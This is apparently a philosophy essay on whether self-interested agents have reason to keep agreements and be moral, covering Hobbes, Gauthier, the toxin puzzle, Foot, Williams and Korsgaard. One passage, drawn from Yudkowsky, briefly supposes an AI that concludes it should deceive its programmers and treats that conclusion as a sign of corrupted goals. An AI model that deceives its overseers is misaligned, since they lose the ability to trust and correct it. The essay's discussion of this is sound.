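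The reply doesn't cover every promise. Hobbes says that two people who exchange promises have made no covenant if neither has any assurance that the other will perform. The strangers who trade by post are in this position if no court can enforce their agreement, so neither acts unjustly by sending junk. Hobbes is defending covenants in which one party has already performed, or in which some power can force the other to perform. In the second case, keeping the covenant is ordinary prudence, because Hobbes wants the punishment to be greater than the gain from breaking it.

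The difficult case is one in which one party has already done his part and nobody can force the other to do the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Prisoner's Dilemma quotes Hume's story of two farmers, one whose corn is ripe today and another whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. Each expects the other to let him down, so neither helps and both lose their harvests. Suppose instead that one farmer has already spent a day working in his neighbour's field. Hobbes would tell the neighbour to return the favour, because people who see him fail to do so will stop helping him.

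Hobbes's advice to keep covenants is good for a man who needs allies to stay alive, because even a small risk of discovery is too much for him. But the neighbour may live in a peaceful country, and may have sold his farm and be leaving the next morning. At worst he risks a bad name in a village he will never see again. Hobbes also speaks of a man who "declareth" that he may break covenants when it suits him, which a cheat who leaves quietly does not do.

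Hobbes knew that some people would help anyway. He says a truly just man scorns to owe the contentment of his life to fraud or breach of promise. But he thought such men were rare, and he relied on a powerful sovereign to make the others keep their covenants. Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, calls this reliance on a sovereign a political answer to the Foole. Gauthier wanted a moral answer, in which people come to keep their agreements by reasoning about their own interests.

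### Rule egoism

Another way to defend Hobbes is to say that he was recommending a rule, not each act of keeping it. According to rule egoism, an act is right if it follows the set of rules that the agent would benefit most from living by. The departing neighbour may have lived for years by the rule "help those who have helped you", and it may have saved several of his harvests. A rule egoist can say that he should therefore keep it on his last day too.

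But he adopted the rule for his own advantage, and keeping it on the last day brings him none. He would do better with the rule "help those who have helped you, unless you are leaving and nobody will hear about it". If he adds every other exception of this kind, he ends up with the rule "do whatever benefits you most", and he would act exactly the same way under rule egoism as under rational egoism.

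A rule egoist has to show that the rule with exceptions is worse for him than it looks. It could be worse because other people can tell which rule he follows and treat him accordingly, or because he is a poor judge of which exceptions are safe.

### Constrained maximizers

Gauthier based his later theory on people's ability to tell whether others will cooperate. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he gave up his 1967 conclusion that considerations of advantage could never justify accepting a real disadvantage. He compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always picks the act with the greatest expected benefit to himself. A constrained maximizer is disposed to cooperate with people she expects to cooperate, even when defecting would benefit her more. She defects against anyone she expects to defect, which protects her from being exploited.

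She also insists on roughly fair terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains Gauthier's test, which measures each person's concession relative to the most she could have hoped for. The best agreement makes the largest of these relative concessions as small as possible. Suppose two partners can run a business so that the first gains 100 and the second nothing, or the first gains nothing and the second 50, or anything on a straight line in between. They should settle on 50 for the first and 25 for the second, so that each gives up half. This fills a gap in the 1967 thesis, which left open how much everyone should gain from a moral system.

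A constrained maximizer behaves differently from a prudent straightforward maximizer only when ordinary incentives no longer favor cooperation. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, gives the example of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of rounds. Both types may play Tit for Tat for a while, but only a constrained maximizer will cooperate in the last round, if she expects her partner to be constrained too, even though she gains nothing by doing so. On Gauthier's view, her disposition benefits her because it leads others to offer her agreements they wouldn't offer a straightforward maximizer.

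Whether this benefit is large enough depends on how often people recognise each other correctly. Suppose people meet at random in pairs and play a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Someone who exploits a cooperator gets 1, and the victim gets 0. Two cooperators get u″ each, and two defectors get a smaller amount, u′, each. A share r of the population are constrained maximizers. When two of them meet, with probability p they recognise each other and cooperate, and otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, with probability q she mistakes him for one of her own type and he exploits her, and otherwise both defect.

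A constrained maximizer can therefore count on u′, plus a gain of u″ − u′ when she cooperates with another of her type, minus a loss of u′ when someone exploits her. Her expected payoff is

u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′.

A straightforward maximizer also gets u′, plus a gain of 1 − u′ whenever he fools a constrained maximizer. His expected payoff is

u′ + rq(1 − u′).

Hers is higher if rp(u″ − u′) is greater than rq(1 − u′) + (1 − r)qu′. Dividing both sides by rq(u″ − u′) gives Gauthier's condition:

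p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)].

The left side compares how often constrained maximizers find each other with how often cheats fool them. The first term on the right compares what a cheat gains by exploiting someone with what two people gain by cooperating. The last term reflects what constrained maximizers lose to cheats, and it grows as constrained maximizers become rarer.

If u′ is 1/3 and u″ is 2/3, the condition reduces to p/q > 1 + 1/r. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, then p/q is 4, so r must be greater than 1/3.

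| Share of constrained maximizers | Constrained maximizer's payoff | Straightforward maximizer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.360 |
| 1/3 | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| 0.5 | 0.433 | 0.400 |

Constrained maximizers do better than cheats when they make up half the population. When they make up only a fifth, a constrained maximizer's losses to cheats cancel her gains from people like herself, and she would do better as a cheat. If people tend to copy whoever is doing well, constrained maximizers will take over if their starting share is above a third and die out if it is below. Gauthier's argument therefore gives the first honest person in a community of cheats no reason to constrain herself.

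It also fails if people are bad at judging character. With these payoffs, constraint never pays unless p is more than twice q, even when nearly everyone is constrained. In an earlier essay, Gauthier had argued that a constrained maximizer must do better because she has some chance of making and keeping agreements, while a straightforward maximizer has none. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) points out that her expected gains from those agreements must also outweigh her losses to cheats. It adds that each player's skill at judging others must be common knowledge. A constrained maximizer cooperates only if she expects her partner to cooperate, so she needs to know how likely he is to recognise her, and he needs to know the same about her.

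### Can people tell who will defect?

Gauthier uses "translucency" for the degree to which others can tell an agent's disposition before they deal with it. He thought that people are somewhere between opaque, giving nothing away, and transparent, unable to hide anything. The economist Robert Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested this in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). They had groups of three strangers talk for half an hour. Each person then played one Prisoner's Dilemma for money with each of the other two, choosing in secret, and predicted what each of them would do.

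After half an hour of conversation, players cooperated in about 74 per cent of their choices. When they predicted that someone would cooperate, they were right about 81 per cent of the time. When they predicted that someone would defect, they were right about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for random guesses. The conversation therefore helped them predict who would defect.

The players may not have learned enough about each other for Gauthier's purposes. The percentages imply that they expected cooperation from about 89 per cent of cooperators and about 60 per cent of defectors. If we treat the cooperators as constrained maximizers, and assume that two people judge each other independently, p is about 0.79 (0.89 squared) and q is about 0.6, so p/q is about 1.3. For constraint to be advantageous with the payoffs in the table, p/q would have to be above 2 even if nearly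 everyone were constrained. Constrained maximizers would do better at the lower ratio if cheating brought only slightly more than mutual cooperation and mutual defection brought much less. With u′ at 0.1, u″ at 0.9 and 74 per cent of people constrained, a ratio of about 1.2 is enough.

This is only a rough calculation. Some of the cooperators probably liked their partners or thought cheating was wrong, and there is no evidence that they would have defected against a known cheat. On the other hand, the players were laboratory volunteers with no special practice in deceiving people.

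A skilled liar can do better than an honest person. Suppose half the population is constrained, and constrained maximizers trust ordinary cheats 20 per cent of the time. They trust one unusually good liar 80 per cent of the time, as often as they trust each other. His expected payoff is 0.6, and an honest person's is 0.433. It seems most profitable, then, to be a straightforward maximizer who looks like a constrained one. Gauthier answers that constrained maximizers have every reason to get better at spotting such people, and that few of us can keep up the pretence. That may be true of most people, but under his theory someone still has less reason to be honest the better he is at lying, and people have more reason to cheat the trusting than the shrewd.

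Capraro and Halpern (2016) use "translucency" in a different sense. In their model, a player believes that others may notice his actual decision to defect, for instance because they sense his guilt. Wide pupils can give a liar away, and professional poker players watch for similar signs. Suppose a player is sure that his partner will cooperate unless the partner notices his decision to defect, in which case the partner will defect too. If each player gets 2/3 when both cooperate and 1/3 when both defect, and a player who defects alone gets 1, then defecting is the worse choice when the partner's chance of noticing is more than a half.

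This could explain why many people cooperate in experiments, but it doesn't show that they are constraining themselves. McClennen makes the same point about a game in which both players can keep revising their choices until neither wants to change. Neither can defect alone, because the other would see it and respond, so a straightforward maximizer will also cooperate. Gauthier and the Foole disagree about someone who already has the other person's cooperation and can keep it whatever he does.

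### What if everyone is choosing a disposition?

Gauthier asks each person to choose the disposition that is best for her, taking everyone else's as given. Sobel (1993), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, asks what happens if other people's dispositions depend on hers. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning fits only a single person entering a population of simple rule-followers. Two rational people facing each other will both choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

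Suppose just two people are choosing their dispositions, with p and q still at 0.8 and 0.2. If the other person chooses constraint, I can expect 0.6 by choosing it too and 0.467 by staying straightforward. If he stays straightforward, I can expect 0.267 from constraint and 0.333 from straightforwardness. So each of us should choose constraint if we think the other will, and not otherwise. Both choices can be rational, and we can't tell from the theory which one the other person will make.

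Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. A hunter who goes after the stag by himself gets nothing, but if he is confident that the other will join him, he has no temptation to hunt hare instead. According to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier decided in the 1990s that a theory of rational cooperation has to solve an assurance game rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. An assurance game is easier to solve, since people only need to trust each other. But the Foole was asking about covenants he would gain by breaking, and he can agree that he should hunt the stag with a reliable friend because he gains by doing so.

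Two constrained maximizers who recognise each other could still fail to cooperate. If each is disposed to do whatever the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both satisfy their dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Prisoner's Dilemma also describes a worse combination, in which one player intends to match the other's choice and the second intends to do the opposite of the first, so they can't both succeed. The philosopher Peter Danielson avoids relying on intentions by modelling the players as computer programs that can read one another.

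Sobel also disputes Gauthier's claim that cooperation breaks down unless the cooperators exclude straightforward maximizers. He describes a Prisoner's Dilemma with three players, two of them constrained. Both know that the third will defect, but they cooperate anyway and get 3 each. If one of the two became straightforward and defected, the other would get only 1 by cooperating alone, so he would defect too, and the one who changed would end up with 2. Each of the two therefore does better by staying constrained, even though the third benefits from their cooperation. This helps Gauthier by showing that constraint can be advantageous even when the cooperators don't exclude every defector. But the third player has no reason to change, since the other two will cooperate whether he does or not.

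### Is it rational to act on a useful disposition?

Suppose all the conditions hold and a woman does better over her life as a constrained maximizer. She has made an agreement, the other side has done its part, and she could back out without anyone knowing. Gauthier thinks if it is rational to have the disposition, it is also rational to act on it. Many of his critics accept that the disposition is useful to her but deny that this makes keeping the agreement rational.

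Parfit gave a well-known example of how it can be rational to make oneself irrational. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to kill his children one by one unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a short time. He tells the robber that he loves his children, so please go ahead and kill them. The robber sees that threats are now useless and leaves. Taking the drug was rational, but what the man said and did under its influence was not. Parfit called this rational irrationality. He thought the same could be true of constraint, so that a person could have good reason to become someone who keeps agreements, yet act irrationally in keeping one when breaking it would pay.

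In his 2001 essay, Parfit added cases about threats. A man who always carries out his threats may do well because people give in to him. Eventually he threatens to blow up himself and a neighbour, and the neighbour refuses to give in. If any act is rational when it comes from an advantageous disposition, then it is rational for him to set off the bomb, which hardly anyone would accept.

Sobel objects to the underlying idea that we should judge a way of choosing by whether having it benefits us. He thinks a desire for wealth can be rational even in someone who is sure that only people who don't want wealth ever get it. Such a person would be better off without the desire, but that doesn't make the desire irrational.

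Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, from 1983, isolates the problem. A billionaire shows you a drink that will make you very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and the money will be in your account by morning. You don't have to drink it to keep the money. You may not arrange a penalty for not drinking, or have someone hypnotise you.

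Most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You know this tonight, so if you expect to be reasonable tomorrow, you expect not to drink, and it is hard to see how you can sincerely intend something you expect not to do. Kavka concluded that people can't form an intention just because having it would be useful, if they have no reason to carry it out. The woman with the agreement is in a similar position. A partner who can read her character rewards her for intending to keep her word, but once she has the reward, keeping her word only leaves her worse off.

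McClennen thinks she can escape by being resolute. A resolute person chooses the plan that is best for her and then carries out her part because she decided to, without reconsidering each step as if it stood alone. On McClennen's account, she never acts against her preferences among the actions open to her. She prefers drinking the toxin, as the last step of a plan that has made her rich, to abandoning the plan. She does go against her preference for a day of health over a day of illness, considered apart from the plan. McClennen therefore thinks it may be misleading to call her a constrained maximizer. He argues that rational people who know each other to be rational owe it to themselves to cooperate, since each advances her own interests by doing so.

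McClennen can admit that the illness makes her worse off and that nothing later makes up for it, and still hold that she most prefers to drink. Drinking would then be rational on the instrumental theory of rationality, which tells people to act on their preferences whatever they are about. A rational egoist will answer that she ought to pour the toxin away and enjoy her million. One might suspect that McClennen has only changed the example by giving her a new desire to stick to plans for its own sake. If this desire counts toward her advantage, she may lose nothing by drinking, but McClennen doesn't need to claim that.

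Gauthier moved towards McClennen's view and used it to deal with threats. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he held that it is rational to carry out a plan only if doing so leaves the agent better off than if she had never adopted it. Drinking the toxin passes this test, because the person who drinks it is still a million dollars ahead. Setting off the bomb fails it, because the man would have done better never to have made the threat. The test doesn't require anyone to keep an agreement that has turned out worse for her than no agreement, and neither did being "prudent but trustworthy" in his 1967 paper.

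It doesn't show that an act is rational because it belongs to a useful plan. Critics can still ask why, in the afternoon, the woman should care how she would have done if she had never made the plan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractarianism, Gauthier proposed a different idea of rational action in 2013, on which rational cooperators look for an outcome that can't be made better for one person without making it worse for another. He denied that this gives them any motive beyond self-interest. Uzan-Milofsky had already objected to earlier versions of his theory that people whose own interest conflicts with the mutual interest will naturally follow their own. If they don't, she argues, it is because Gauthier has built a demand for impartiality into his definition of rationality, which makes morality an assumption of the theory rather than its result.

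Both sides can accept that a resolute person gets the million, that a person who decides afresh each afternoon does not, and that drinking the toxin is disadvantageous. They disagree about whether "rational" applies to the best way of choosing over a lifetime or to the best choice at each moment, and no further fact about the toxin will settle that. Resoluteness also helps only people who have it, because someone who merely sees that it would be useful will fail the brain scan.

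Resoluteness is also not a moral trait in itself, since nobody benefits from the drinking. And it doesn't apply to the woman selling the car with the failing gearbox. She hasn't agreed to tell the buyer anything, and he can't read her character well enough to reward her for honesty. Gauthier could say that she would have agreed to a rule of disclosure in a fair bargain among rational people. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an old objection to such arguments, that a hypothetical agreement is not an agreement. She has received nothing from this buyer in return for being honest, so she has no plan to complete.

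### Rules as protection against one's own mistakes

Someone who concludes that breaking a rule would benefit them may be mistaken. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and AI, used this point to defend strict rules in *Ethical Injunctions* (2008). He was thinking mainly of people who want to do good and believe that the greater good requires something terrible. His central example is the rule never to murder an innocent person who has helped you, even if it is the right thing to do. He defends this paradoxical-sounding rule on the grounds that if you ever conclude you should commit such a murder, you are far more likely to be mistaken than right.

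Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect such mistakes. The first is that people run on what he calls "corrupted hardware", so someone who decides to rob banks for the good of humanity has probably been influenced by self-interest without noticing. The second is that some acts are gambles that usually bring a small gain but occasionally go disastrously wrong, for reasons the person never thought of. Lies can be like this, because a liar has to keep protecting them from every truth that might expose them. Yudkowsky thinks self-deception is worse still, because a person who doesn't know how things really stand can't even guess how much harm the mistake might do.

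The same reasoning applies to a person who considers only her own advantage. Suppose the treasurer of a club could take 1,500 dollars from its funds. She puts the chance of discovery at 1 per cent, and discovery would cost her 40,000 dollars in fines and lost work. By her own estimate, she gains 1,100 dollars on average. But if club treasurers who feel as safe as she does are in fact caught 5 per cent of the time, she loses 500 dollars on average, and a rule against taking the money would serve her better than her own judgement.

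Yudkowsky argues that correcting her estimate may not be a safe substitute for a rule, because whatever distorted the treasurer's first calculation can distort the correction too. If people like her are caught one time in twenty, she could put 5 per cent into the calculation, see that theft doesn't pay and leave the money alone. But she may tell herself that the other treasurers were careless and that the 5 per cent doesn't apply to her. Yudkowsky also observes that people who think they have outgrown their ethics always argue for being less strict, which one wouldn't expect if they were simply correcting errors. This is plausible, though it is an impression rather than the result of a study. He advises people at least to decide whether they can trust themselves before they are strongly tempted.

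Yudkowsky illustrates the point with an AI whose programmers haven't finished giving it its goals. If it ever concludes that it ought to deceive them, the most likely explanation is that something has gone wrong with those goals. He would want it to shut down without first calculating whether it should, because it would use the same faulty goals in the calculation. He admitted he didn't know how to build such a system.

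A strict rule will sometimes be wrong. In the Second World War, Norwegian saboteurs boarded a ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear research. The watchman found them, believed they were escaping the Gestapo and let them stay. Their leader, Knut Haukelid, considered warning him but decided a warning might endanger the mission, and 18 people died when the ferry sank. Yudkowsky says he can't condemn the decision, even though Germany very likely wouldn't have built a bomb anyway. He doesn't know whether he can endorse rules that allow no exceptions.

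This defence of rule egoism relies less on other people than any of the others. The treasurer has a reason to follow her rule even if nobody can read her character and she has made no agreement with anyone. She can accept that safe thefts exist and deny only that she can reliably pick them out. But the rule protects her only from mistakes about her own interests. If she commits a theft that ruins the club's members but never harms her, she has made no mistake by her own standard, whereas Yudkowsky's well-meaning bank robber has failed by his. Some opportunities are also as safe as they look. If the seller of the car is right that nobody will ever trace the fault to her, she loses 1,500 dollars by following a rule of honesty and gets no protection in return.

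## Does an agent without a moral system have any reason to be good?

A seller whom nobody will catch may still think she has a reason to tell the buyer about a faulty gearbox if she accepts some standard besides her own advantage. If she accepts no other standard, it is hard to say what the reason could be, and philosophers disagree about whether she has one.

### Two sellers

Suppose Ruth and Clare are both about to move abroad, and each is selling a car with a failing gearbox. Telling the buyer would cost either of them 1,500 dollars. Ruth has a moral system that includes a principle against hiding a fault from someone who is paying her. Clare has no moral system and judges her conduct only by her own advantage, though she wishes her buyer no harm.

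Clare's decision is easy, and she says nothing. Ruth can tell the buyer and lose the money, or keep quiet and feel guilty. Unless the guilt would be worse for her than losing the money, her two standards conflict and she has to choose between them.

Clare is fairly easy to predict, because any good she does is a by-product of looking after herself. In a country where courts make sellers pay for faults they hide, she would be as honest as Ruth, but only until the courts stopped. Philippa Foot, in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), mentions that Immanuel Kant described this kind of truthfulness in his early lectures. Its principle is not to lie *if* lying would harm you. Clare would also be generous only when it benefited her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism points out that an egoist might profit more from helping the local opera society refurbish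 its hall than from giving to famine relief, and would then have to rank the opera first.

Ruth's honesty doesn't depend on the courts, though she may give in to temptation. And if her principles were bad, she might do harm that nobody could bribe her to stop. A buyer with a good lawyer may be as safe with Clare as with Ruth, but a buyer without legal protection has much more reason to prefer Ruth.

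The two women also respond to different arguments. To persuade Ruth, a friend might point out that the gearbox could fail on a motorway with the buyer's children in the car. Clare would need a reward, a threat, or evidence that she was more likely to be found out than she had thought.

If both keep quiet, they wrong their buyers in the same way. Ruth can recognise that she deserves blame, and may send the money back. To Clare, blame is a nuisance, like a parking fine. Blaming her may still be fair, since we don't usually withdraw a moral judgement when we learn that the person was never going to care about it. We do withdraw blame from a small child because she can't understand what she has done wrong, but Clare does understand. Some real people are harder to classify, which is one reason for the interest in experiments on psychopathy.

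### Kant's shopkeeper

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fixed price, so that even a child can buy from him without being overcharged. The shopkeeper does this because a reputation for fair dealing is good for business. Kant says that he acts in conformity with duty but not from duty, and that his conduct therefore has no moral worth.

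The child still pays a fair price, and the shopkeeper still does the right thing. The Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard explained how this is possible in *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912). When I ask whether I ought to pay my bills, I am asking only whether I ought to see that the tradesmen get what I promised them. My motive is irrelevant to that question. If I pay because I am afraid of the county court, I have done what I ought, though not as I ought. Clare can therefore do many right acts with excellent effects, but her motive gives them no moral goodness.

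Kant thought that only the motive of duty gives an act moral worth. He imagined a kind man whose grief has left him without sympathy for others. If the man goes on helping people because it is his duty, Kant says, his help has genuine moral worth for the first time. On this view, no agent without a moral system can be morally good, however loving it is.

Foot thinks Kant was led to this partly by a mistaken psychology. Kant believed that everyone who acts from any motive other than respect for the moral law is pursuing their own pleasure or happiness. If so, all of them would be like the shopkeeper. But a man can want his sick neighbour to get better without thinking about duty or what he will gain. Foot says that honest dealing may happen to further someone's career, but it is no coincidence that charitable acts further the good of others, because that is what a charitable person wants.

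Prichard also disagreed with Kant here. He thought that acts done from gratitude, family affection or public spirit are good in their own way, and that the best person has these motives as well as a sense of duty. A doctor, for example, might look after her patients both because she is interested in them and because she thinks she ought to.

So an agent without a moral system can be morally good if it cares about others for their own sake. Kant's grieving man shows that sympathy can fail, and a person who relied on it might be less careful with a buyer she disliked. But caring about someone can be more than a passing feeling. Foot excludes people who are kind or honest only when they feel like it, and she points out that people work hard for causes they are devoted to even when thinking about the cause doesn't move them. She admits that honesty is harder to explain this way than charity,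 because no single aim corresponds to it and an honest act occasionally seems to do nobody any good. Even then, she says, a person may want to live openly and in good faith with her neighbours. None of this gives Clare a reason to be good, because she wants none of these things.

### What counts as a moral agent

Some definitions of a moral agent don't mention motives. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders count something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. A program that manages a hospital's drug supplies and learns from experience could qualify, even if it has no feelings and understands nothing about morality. Floridi and Sanders distinguish being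 accountable for harm, which only means being its source, from being responsible for it, and they don't suggest that we blame such a program. If it does harm, we can modify, isolate or delete it.

Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, requires more of a moral agent. He thinks it must be able to respond adequately to moral reasons and must generally be responsible for what it does, which takes awareness of the relevant consequences and control over the act. It must also have intentions, though he doesn't think it has to be conscious. He argues that people competently judge who is a moral agent without first finding out who is conscious. One might object that we do know other humans are conscious, so he bases this argument on non-humans, where we don't know. He thinks no artificial agent yet meets all the conditions. A machine might reach good moral decisions by deferring to someone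 else's judgement, but then it wouldn't be responsible for them.

Clare is a moral agent by Gudmunsen's definition if she can respond to the buyer's plight, even though she doesn't. Someone who can't respond to moral reasons is not a moral agent, even if he can recite all the rules.

Floridi and Sanders's definition is useful for finding the source of some harm and stopping it. But it is based only on what an agent can cause, so it doesn't distinguish a shopkeeper who is fair because it is profitable from one who is fair because it is right. Floridi and Sanders could answer that they never meant it to. To decide whom we can fairly blame, or whose acts have moral worth, we need something closer to Gudmunsen's account.

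### Prichard's charge

Clare knows she is wronging the buyer and asks why she shouldn't. Prichard thought many of the great moral philosophers, including Plato, Butler and Mill, had tried to answer this question by showing that acting morally makes us happier. He thought answering this way was a mistake even if they were right about happiness.

Suppose someone convinces Clare that she will lose months of sleep if she hides the fault. She now *wants* to tell the buyer, just as a patient wants to take his medicine once he hears that it will cure him. But she has learned nothing about whether she *ought* to. If she tells the buyer for this reason, she is like Kant's shopkeeper, who is honest with his customers because it is good for business.

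Prichard also rejected the idea that we ought to do certain things because of the good they produce. Our feeling that we ought to pay a debt, he said, doesn't come from thinking about the comfort the money will bring the creditor. And a just decision between two people often doesn't do the most good.

In Prichard's view, we simply see that we have an obligation, just as we see that a three-sided figure must have three angles. We may need more facts first. I might see no reason to give a man a present until I remember that he once did me a kindness, but after that there is nothing left to prove. Someone who begins to doubt whether 7 × 4 is 28 should do the sum again, and someone who doubts whether he ought to pay his debts should put himself in the debtor's position, if only in imagination. Hurka says in *Underivative Duty* (2014) that other philosophers of the period shared Prichard's main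 views, but that Prichard often stated them most forcefully and defended them best.

This is good advice for Ruth if the thought of 1,500 dollars has begun to make her wonder whether she owes the buyer the truth. It helps Clare less, because she can picture the buyer stranded on the hard shoulder and agree that she morally ought to have told him. She wants to know why she should do what she morally ought to do, and Prichard has answered a different question. If she couldn't see the obligation at all, he would have to say, as he does of people who disagree over their duties, that her moral thinking was undeveloped or that she hadn't thought carefully enough, but this would give her no reason to change.

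### Foot's comparison with etiquette

Kant distinguished two kinds of "ought". If I tell a traveller he ought to take the 9.15 because I think he is going home, I have to take it back when I learn he is going somewhere else. Kant called this a hypothetical imperative, because it depends on what the person wants or what is in his interest. A categorical imperative applies to people whatever they want. The moral "ought" seems to be categorical, since nobody would take back "you ought to have told him" on learning that Clare didn't care.

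Foot replies that the rules of etiquette apply in the same way. Someone who receives an invitation written in the third person should answer in the third person, even if he thinks this is nonsense. A club secretary who tells a member that he shouldn't bring ladies into the smoking room doesn't say he was mistaken when he hears that the member is resigning tomorrow. Yet hardly anyone thinks that these rules give a reason to a person who cares nothing about etiquette or the club. So a rule can apply to Clare regardless of what she wants and still give her no reason to follow it.

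A Kantian therefore has to find something more in the moral "ought", and Foot couldn't see what it was. People speak of the "binding force" of morality, or say that we simply have to do what is right. Foot suspects that these phrases only express the feelings that a strict moral upbringing leaves behind. We can feel that we have to do something when nothing is making us, just as we can feel that we are falling when we aren't moving.

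Foot concludes that an amoral man can be a villain without being inconsistent. He needn't be irrational either. Irrational people defeat their own purposes, but Clare, for example, gets the money she wanted. His selfishness may ruin his life, and if it does, he has made a mistake about his life, but insisting that he "ought" to act differently won't prove that to him.

Many readers have found this conclusion dangerous because it makes people's reasons to be just depend on whether they happen to care about justice. Foot replies with the example of the siege of Leningrad in the Second World War, when only the citizens' loyalty protected the city from the German army. The citizens weren't troubled that this loyalty depended on what people happened to care about. She suggests that we think of ourselves as volunteers fighting together for liberty and justice.

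But Clare never volunteered. Foot also later decided that her own argument was flawed. A forum post, *Furthering Philippa Foot*, quotes her as saying that she had taken for granted that reasons have to be based on an agent's desires. Without that assumption, the comparison with etiquette shows only that we can't get a reason out of the word "ought". The harm to the buyer might still be a reason for Clare to speak up, even if she has no desire to prevent it.

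### Williams on the amoralist

Bernard Williams, a British philosopher, defended the assumption that Foot gave up. His essay *Internal and external reasons* begins with the simple idea that a person has a reason to do something if it would satisfy one of her desires, and then refines it. In his example, a man wants a gin and tonic and thinks the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. It would be very odd to say he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it. So a desire gives no reason if it depends on a false belief.

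People can also discover reasons by thinking. They may find a way to fit two plans into one day, or realise which of two conflicting aims matters more to them. They may imagine an outcome more vividly and stop wanting it. Their starting points include loyalties, emotional habits and long-term projects as well as ordinary desires, and many of these may be unselfish. Williams calls all of them together the person's motivational set. Clare has an "internal" reason to tell the buyer if sound deliberation from something in her own set could lead her to do so.

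Suppose nothing an agent cares about could give her a reason to be good. Her friends may insist that she has a reason anyway, which Williams calls an "external" reason. His example comes from a Henry James story in which Owen Wingrave's family tell him he must join the army because his male ancestors were all soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams argues that if something is a reason for a person to act, it must be possible for him to act *because of it*. Owen might come to believe that family honour is a reason to enlist, and enlist because of it, but by then he would care about family honour, so his reason would be internal. To say that he already has the reason, his family must claim that he would come to care about family honour if he deliberated correctly, even though nothing he cares about now would lead him to it. Williams could not see how anyone would reason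 his way to a new motive without starting from an existing one, and thought that all statements about external reasons are probably false.

John McDowell, another British philosopher, replied that people often come to see things correctly without reasoning their way there. Someone who hears only noise in modern music may learn to hear what is good in it through practice and a good teacher. McDowell thinks a person could come to appreciate a moral reason in a similar way, through a better upbringing or even a sudden conversion, and that the reason could have been there all along. This seems right, but Owen's family could say the same about military honour. McDowell would still need to explain how we know whether Owen or his family sees things correctly.

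Williams's view is also a problem for rational egoists. A man may need medicine yet have no interest in his health, even after thinking it over carefully. Williams accepts that this man has no internal reason to take the medicine, but adds that we seldom really believe anyone is so indifferent, because we suspect that at some level he wants to be well. An egoist who uses Williams's argument to excuse Clare from morality must therefore give up the claim that everyone has a reason to pursue their own advantage.

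Very few people are as detached as Clare. In *The amoralist* (1993), a chapter he first published in 1972, Williams distinguishes two people who ask "Why should I do anything?" One is in despair and needs help or hope more than arguments. The other defies morality but still cares about some things. A gangster, for example, may be ruthless in business but devoted to his mother. According to excerpts on Douban, a Chinese website for readers, Williams says that someone with even a minimal concern for others can enter the world of morality by extending that concern, without any fundamentally new kind of thought. If Clare loves her brother, a friend could ask her how she would feel if a stranger sold him this car. The question would give her something to think about, even if she answered that the buyer is not her brother.

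### Korsgaard's argument from agency

Kant believed that knowing that an act is right is enough to give a person a reason to do it. He thought we can know this by pure reason, without any desire, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998) explains. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard developed this idea in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), where she tried to show that anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to morality.

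Clare wants the 1,500 dollars. Unlike a wasp, she can step back from this desire and ask whether to act on it, and then she needs a reason. Korsgaard thinks people get their reasons from descriptions under which they value themselves, such as being a mother, a doctor or a shrewd businesswoman. Clare could question and give up any one of these descriptions, but not all of them, because she is a reflective being who needs reasons to act. By treating any of them as a source of reasons, she treats her humanity, meaning her nature as such a being, as something that matters.

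So far the argument is only about Clare. Korsgaard extends it to other people by adding that reasons are public, as the meanings of words are. If a stranger shouts at Clare in a language she knows, she can't hear the words as mere noise. In the same way, Korsgaard argues, she can't understand the buyer's plea for honesty and treat it as giving her no reason at all, so if her humanity is a source of reasons, his is too.

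The claim that reasons are public is the weakest part of the argument. A chess player understands that her opponent has a reason to take her queen, but this gives her no reason to let him. Clare can likewise understand that the buyer has good reason to want the truth without having a reason to tell him. Korsgaard could say that Clare is arbitrary if she thinks humanity matters only in her own case. Bloomfield said much the same about the con man's self-respect, and Clare can give the same answer, that she values herself because she is herself.

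David Enoch raised a more general doubt in 2006. Suppose Korsgaard has shown that nobody counts as an agent without accepting morality. Clare could reply that she doesn't mind whether she counts as an agent. She will be a "shmagent", which does everything an agent does except accept morality. A Kantian may answer that she can't stop being an agent, since she is looking for reasons even when she asks why she should be one. But even if Clare can't stop being an agent, that doesn't show she has a reason to meet the standards that come with being one.

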